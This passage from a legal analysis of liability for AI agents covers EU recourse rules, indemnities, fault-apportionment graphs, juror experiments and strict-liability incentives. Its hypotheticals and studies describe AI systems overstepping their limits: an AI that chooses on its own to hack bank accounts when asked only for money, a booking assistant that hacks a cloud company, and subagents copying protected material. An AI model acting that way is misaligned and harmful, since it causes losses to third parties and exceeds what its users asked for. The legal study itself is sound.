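Under Article 14, a company that has paid can seek *recourse*, meaning it can try to recover some or all of the money from the other companies liable under the directive. National law determines how much. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, likewise left contribution and recourse to national rules. The developer and the contractor might therefore split the same loss differently in two countries. A claim by the developer against the landlord would depend entirely on national law, because the landlord, as an ordinary deployer, is not liable under the directive.

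Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product can agree to give up its right of recourse against that firm if the firm was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. The EU defines these as firms with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. The waiver helps a small firm sell to a large manufacturer without risking bankruptcy from a recourse claim over one defect, but an injured person can still sue the small firm.

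### What contracts can and cannot shift

The landlord could have made the contractor promise an *indemnity*, meaning that the contractor would repay whatever the landlord had to pay because of the fine-tuning. The neighbors could still sue the landlord, because they never agreed to the indemnity. It also would not help the landlord if the contractor were insolvent, so a careful landlord would ask for proof of insurance as well.

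IMDA's working group in Singapore considered contracts an efficient way to assign such risks in advance. In one example, a company lets agents buy goods and has staff review the purchases weekly, so it negotiates a right to cancel any purchase within a week. Companies that know their own systems can often assign a risk to whoever can prevent it most cheaply and adjust the price to match.

Nguyen and colleagues leave the division of loss between developer and deployer largely to contracts, because both are probably companies that can negotiate. That seems optimistic for agents that change after release. A small contractor has to accept a large developer's standard terms, and a company that downloads an open-weight model usually negotiates nothing. IMDA's group expected the stronger party to push risk onto the weaker one.

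Contracts can occasionally affect an outsider's claim. When Singapore's courts decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care, they can consider the surrounding contracts, and a disclaimer may narrow the duty or rule it out. In the refund case, a disclaimer could weaken the sellers' claim, because they joined the marketplace on terms they could read. It should matter much less to the claims of neighbors who have no contract with anyone involved.

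### Where the percentages come from

To arrive at shares like 20, 30, 40 and 10 percent, American juries generally consider how careless each party was and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. Mukherjee and Chang propose organizing this judgment with a graph whose points are people, companies and AI agents. Each arrow between points shows one party's influence on another, with a label for the kind of influence and a weight for its legal significance.

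An arrow's weight increases with how strongly the act behind it pushed the system toward an unlawful goal, how foreseeable the harm was, and how far the act fell short of reasonable safety. In Mukherjee and Chang's example, an AI system's subagents copy protected material. The developer's arrow is heavy because it had rewarded fast data collection over legal compliance, its own tests had warned of infringement, and its only safeguard was a simple list of blocked sites. A user's arrow is light if they asked for an ordinary market report and heavy if they told the system to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. The arrow from the main agent to its subagents only passes responsibility back to the humans who shaped the system.

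Whoever decides the facts sets the weights. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a single internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, while a series of warnings that managers ignored to make money might justify a heavy one. They accept any scale, in words or numbers, and give no formula for turning weights into shares of a loss.

The choice of scale can decide the case. Suppose a jury marks the landlord's arrow heavy, the developer's and the contractor's moderate, and the tenant's light. If heavy, moderate and light count as 3, 2 and 1, the landlord's share is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. If each step up triples the weight, they count as 9, 3 and 1, and the landlord's share is 9 out of 16, or 56%. If a party becomes liable for the whole loss at 51%, the landlord would owe only its own share under the first scale but everything under the second.

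The graph is still a good checklist because a jury using it must state its reasons for each party separately, including any fine-tuner. Replays could make the causal part less subjective, but they can't measure carelessness or rank two changes that cause harm only in combination.

### How people reassign blame from an AI system

Jurors may also blame the agent itself, which can't pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in an experiment published in November 2026. They recruited 199 people online in the United States and gave each two of four invented cases, about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. This produced 398 sets of answers.

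1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and they divided it again among the other three.
3. The researchers explained rules for dividing a loss, and participants gave their percentages once more while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

In the first step, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. They did so most often in the manuscript case (nearly 40% of answers) and least often in the weight-loss case (about 10%).

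For the manuscript case, three participants started from the same figures, giving the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%.

| Second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer takes over all of the AI system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Every share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| The victim and the user take over more than the AI system's share | 25% | 30% | 45% |

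In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, at least part of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. This figure includes proportional increases in their shares, so it is only worrying if the deployer should answer for everything its AI system does. In 27% of answers, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional increase, which is harder to justify. Under contributory negligence, a victim could lose an entire claim because of such a shift. Laws like California's AB 316 stop defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but jurors may do so on their own.

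Learning the legal rule rarely moved an answer across a threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 answers from people who learned a rule with a threshold, and in 3 of 131 from people who learned rules without one. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% and, without mentioning money, explained that they had assumed the deployer promised to keep the manuscript safe.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution. The evidence is modest. Under the rule with a 51% threshold, the estimated shift in the victim's favor was 6.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to 14.9, so a sizable effect remains possible. Participants also worked alone, heard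 no lawyers, and saw no cases with a separate modifier. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that joint and several liability would not help when the blame moves to the victim.

### Blame along a chain of causes

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, report five online experiments from March 2026 with people in the United Kingdom and the United States. In most versions of the story, an AI system hacks into bank accounts after a request from a user. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The ratings are therefore not shares of a total. These are the average ratings for causing the loss:

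| Version of the story | People | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 54 | 82 | 62 | – |
| The user asks only for money, and the AI system chooses to hack | 56 | 51 | 80 | – |
| The user orders the hacking, and the developer had found the danger in tests but released the system anyway | 81 | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| The user asks only for money, and the developer had not tested enough | 78 | 38 | 73 | 82 |
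| The user asks only for money, and the AI system consists of a language model and a tool that acts | 80 | 25 | 69 (model), 78 (tool) | – |

An initial experiment with 50 people had found a similar gap between an AI system that chose to hack (80) and a user who had asked only for money (42). Whether the AI system also chose its own goal made little difference. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI system ordered a human to hack the accounts, people rated the human as the main cause.

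These intuitions partly match a direction-or-control test. People held the user mainly responsible when the user dictated the method, even though the AI system did the hacking. They also held the developer about equally responsible whether it had ignored its test results or failed to test properly. If jurors judge the same way, a developer gains little from not knowing what its model can do.

The last row is a reason for caution about relying on jurors' percentages. The user did the same thing as in the second row, but the user's rating fell from 51 to 25 when the researchers described the AI system as two components. A defendant's lawyer might get a similar effect by describing every model, tool and memory in the agentic pipeline to a jury. The description may not explain the whole difference, because the groups were recruited separately and the later group was older on average.

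### When everyone took care

Sometimes no one is at fault, as could have been true when Alice's booking assistant hacked the cloud company. Some members of IMDA's group saw a parallel with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighboring mine. Under that case's rule, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto the land can be liable if it escapes, even without being negligent. Other members hesitated to call AI agents dangerous in that sense.

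If the law does nothing, the victim bears the loss. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) treats this as a policy choice like any other and compares the incentives each rule creates. Leaving the loss with the victim can make sense when the victim chose to use the agent and understood its risks, as when a client replaces a lawyer with an AI tool. It makes little sense when the victim is a cyclist who was hit by a partly self-driving car and had no way of knowing that AI was involved.

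To compare the incentives, suppose a company's heating agent causes a $100,000 loss in 2% of buildings each year, so the expected annual harm is $2,000 per building. A new safety check would cost the company $500 per building and halve the risk. A court that knew about the check might find the company negligent for leaving it out, since it prevents $1,000 of expected harm for $500. But assume the check is too new for any court to expect it.

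| Rule | Company's yearly cost per building without the check | With the check | Does it pay to install the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss lies where it falls | $0 | $500 | No |
| The company is strictly liable | $2,000 | $1,500 | Yes |
| The company is strictly liable up to $40,000 per loss | $800 | $900 | No |
| Three companies share strict liability equally | $667 | $833 | No |
| The company is strictly liable and pays the same insurance premium either way | $2,000 | $2,500 | No |
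| The company is strictly liable and pays an insurance premium that reflects the check | $2,000 | $1,500 | Yes |

Strict liability for one company works well here because that company can install the check. If only the developer could install it, a strictly liable landlord would have to pay the developer to do so. Herbosch would therefore let involuntary victims claim against both developers and deployers. Developers would generally face strict liability, and a deployer's duty of care would rise with how much it knew about the agent and its limits.

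Sharing liability equally weakens each company's incentive to pay for the check, because it would keep only a third of the savings. The three could solve this with a contract, or courts could divide the loss according to control, as IMDA's group suggested for contribution claims. A liability cap that is too low has a similar effect. In this example, any cap below $50,000 makes the check a bad investment, and the victim bears everything above the cap. EU countries can't introduce a cap for claims under the Product Liability Directive, because Article 15 forbids national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

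Strict liability can also keep a useful agent off the market. Suppose the company earns $1,200 per building before these costs, and energy savings worth another $600 go to people it can't charge. The agent's total benefit of $1,800 exceeds the $1,500 cost of the check and the remaining harm, but the company would lose $300 per building and withdraw the agent. Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the harm through subsidies or insurance schemes. A flat subsidy of $400 per building would make the agent profitable and still leave the company a reason to install the check. A public fund that paid 60% of every claim would also make the agent profitable, but the company would save money by leaving the check out.

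Private insurance turns a rare large loss into a regular cost that a company can pass on to its customers. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made this point in 1944 when he argued for strict product liability. Insurance works only if insurers can estimate the risk and notice who takes precautions, which is harder when an AI agent's behavior changes after the policy begins. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent. An update to a widely used model could make thousands of agents that control heating fail in the same week, and insurers might then exclude such losses or limit what they pay for them.
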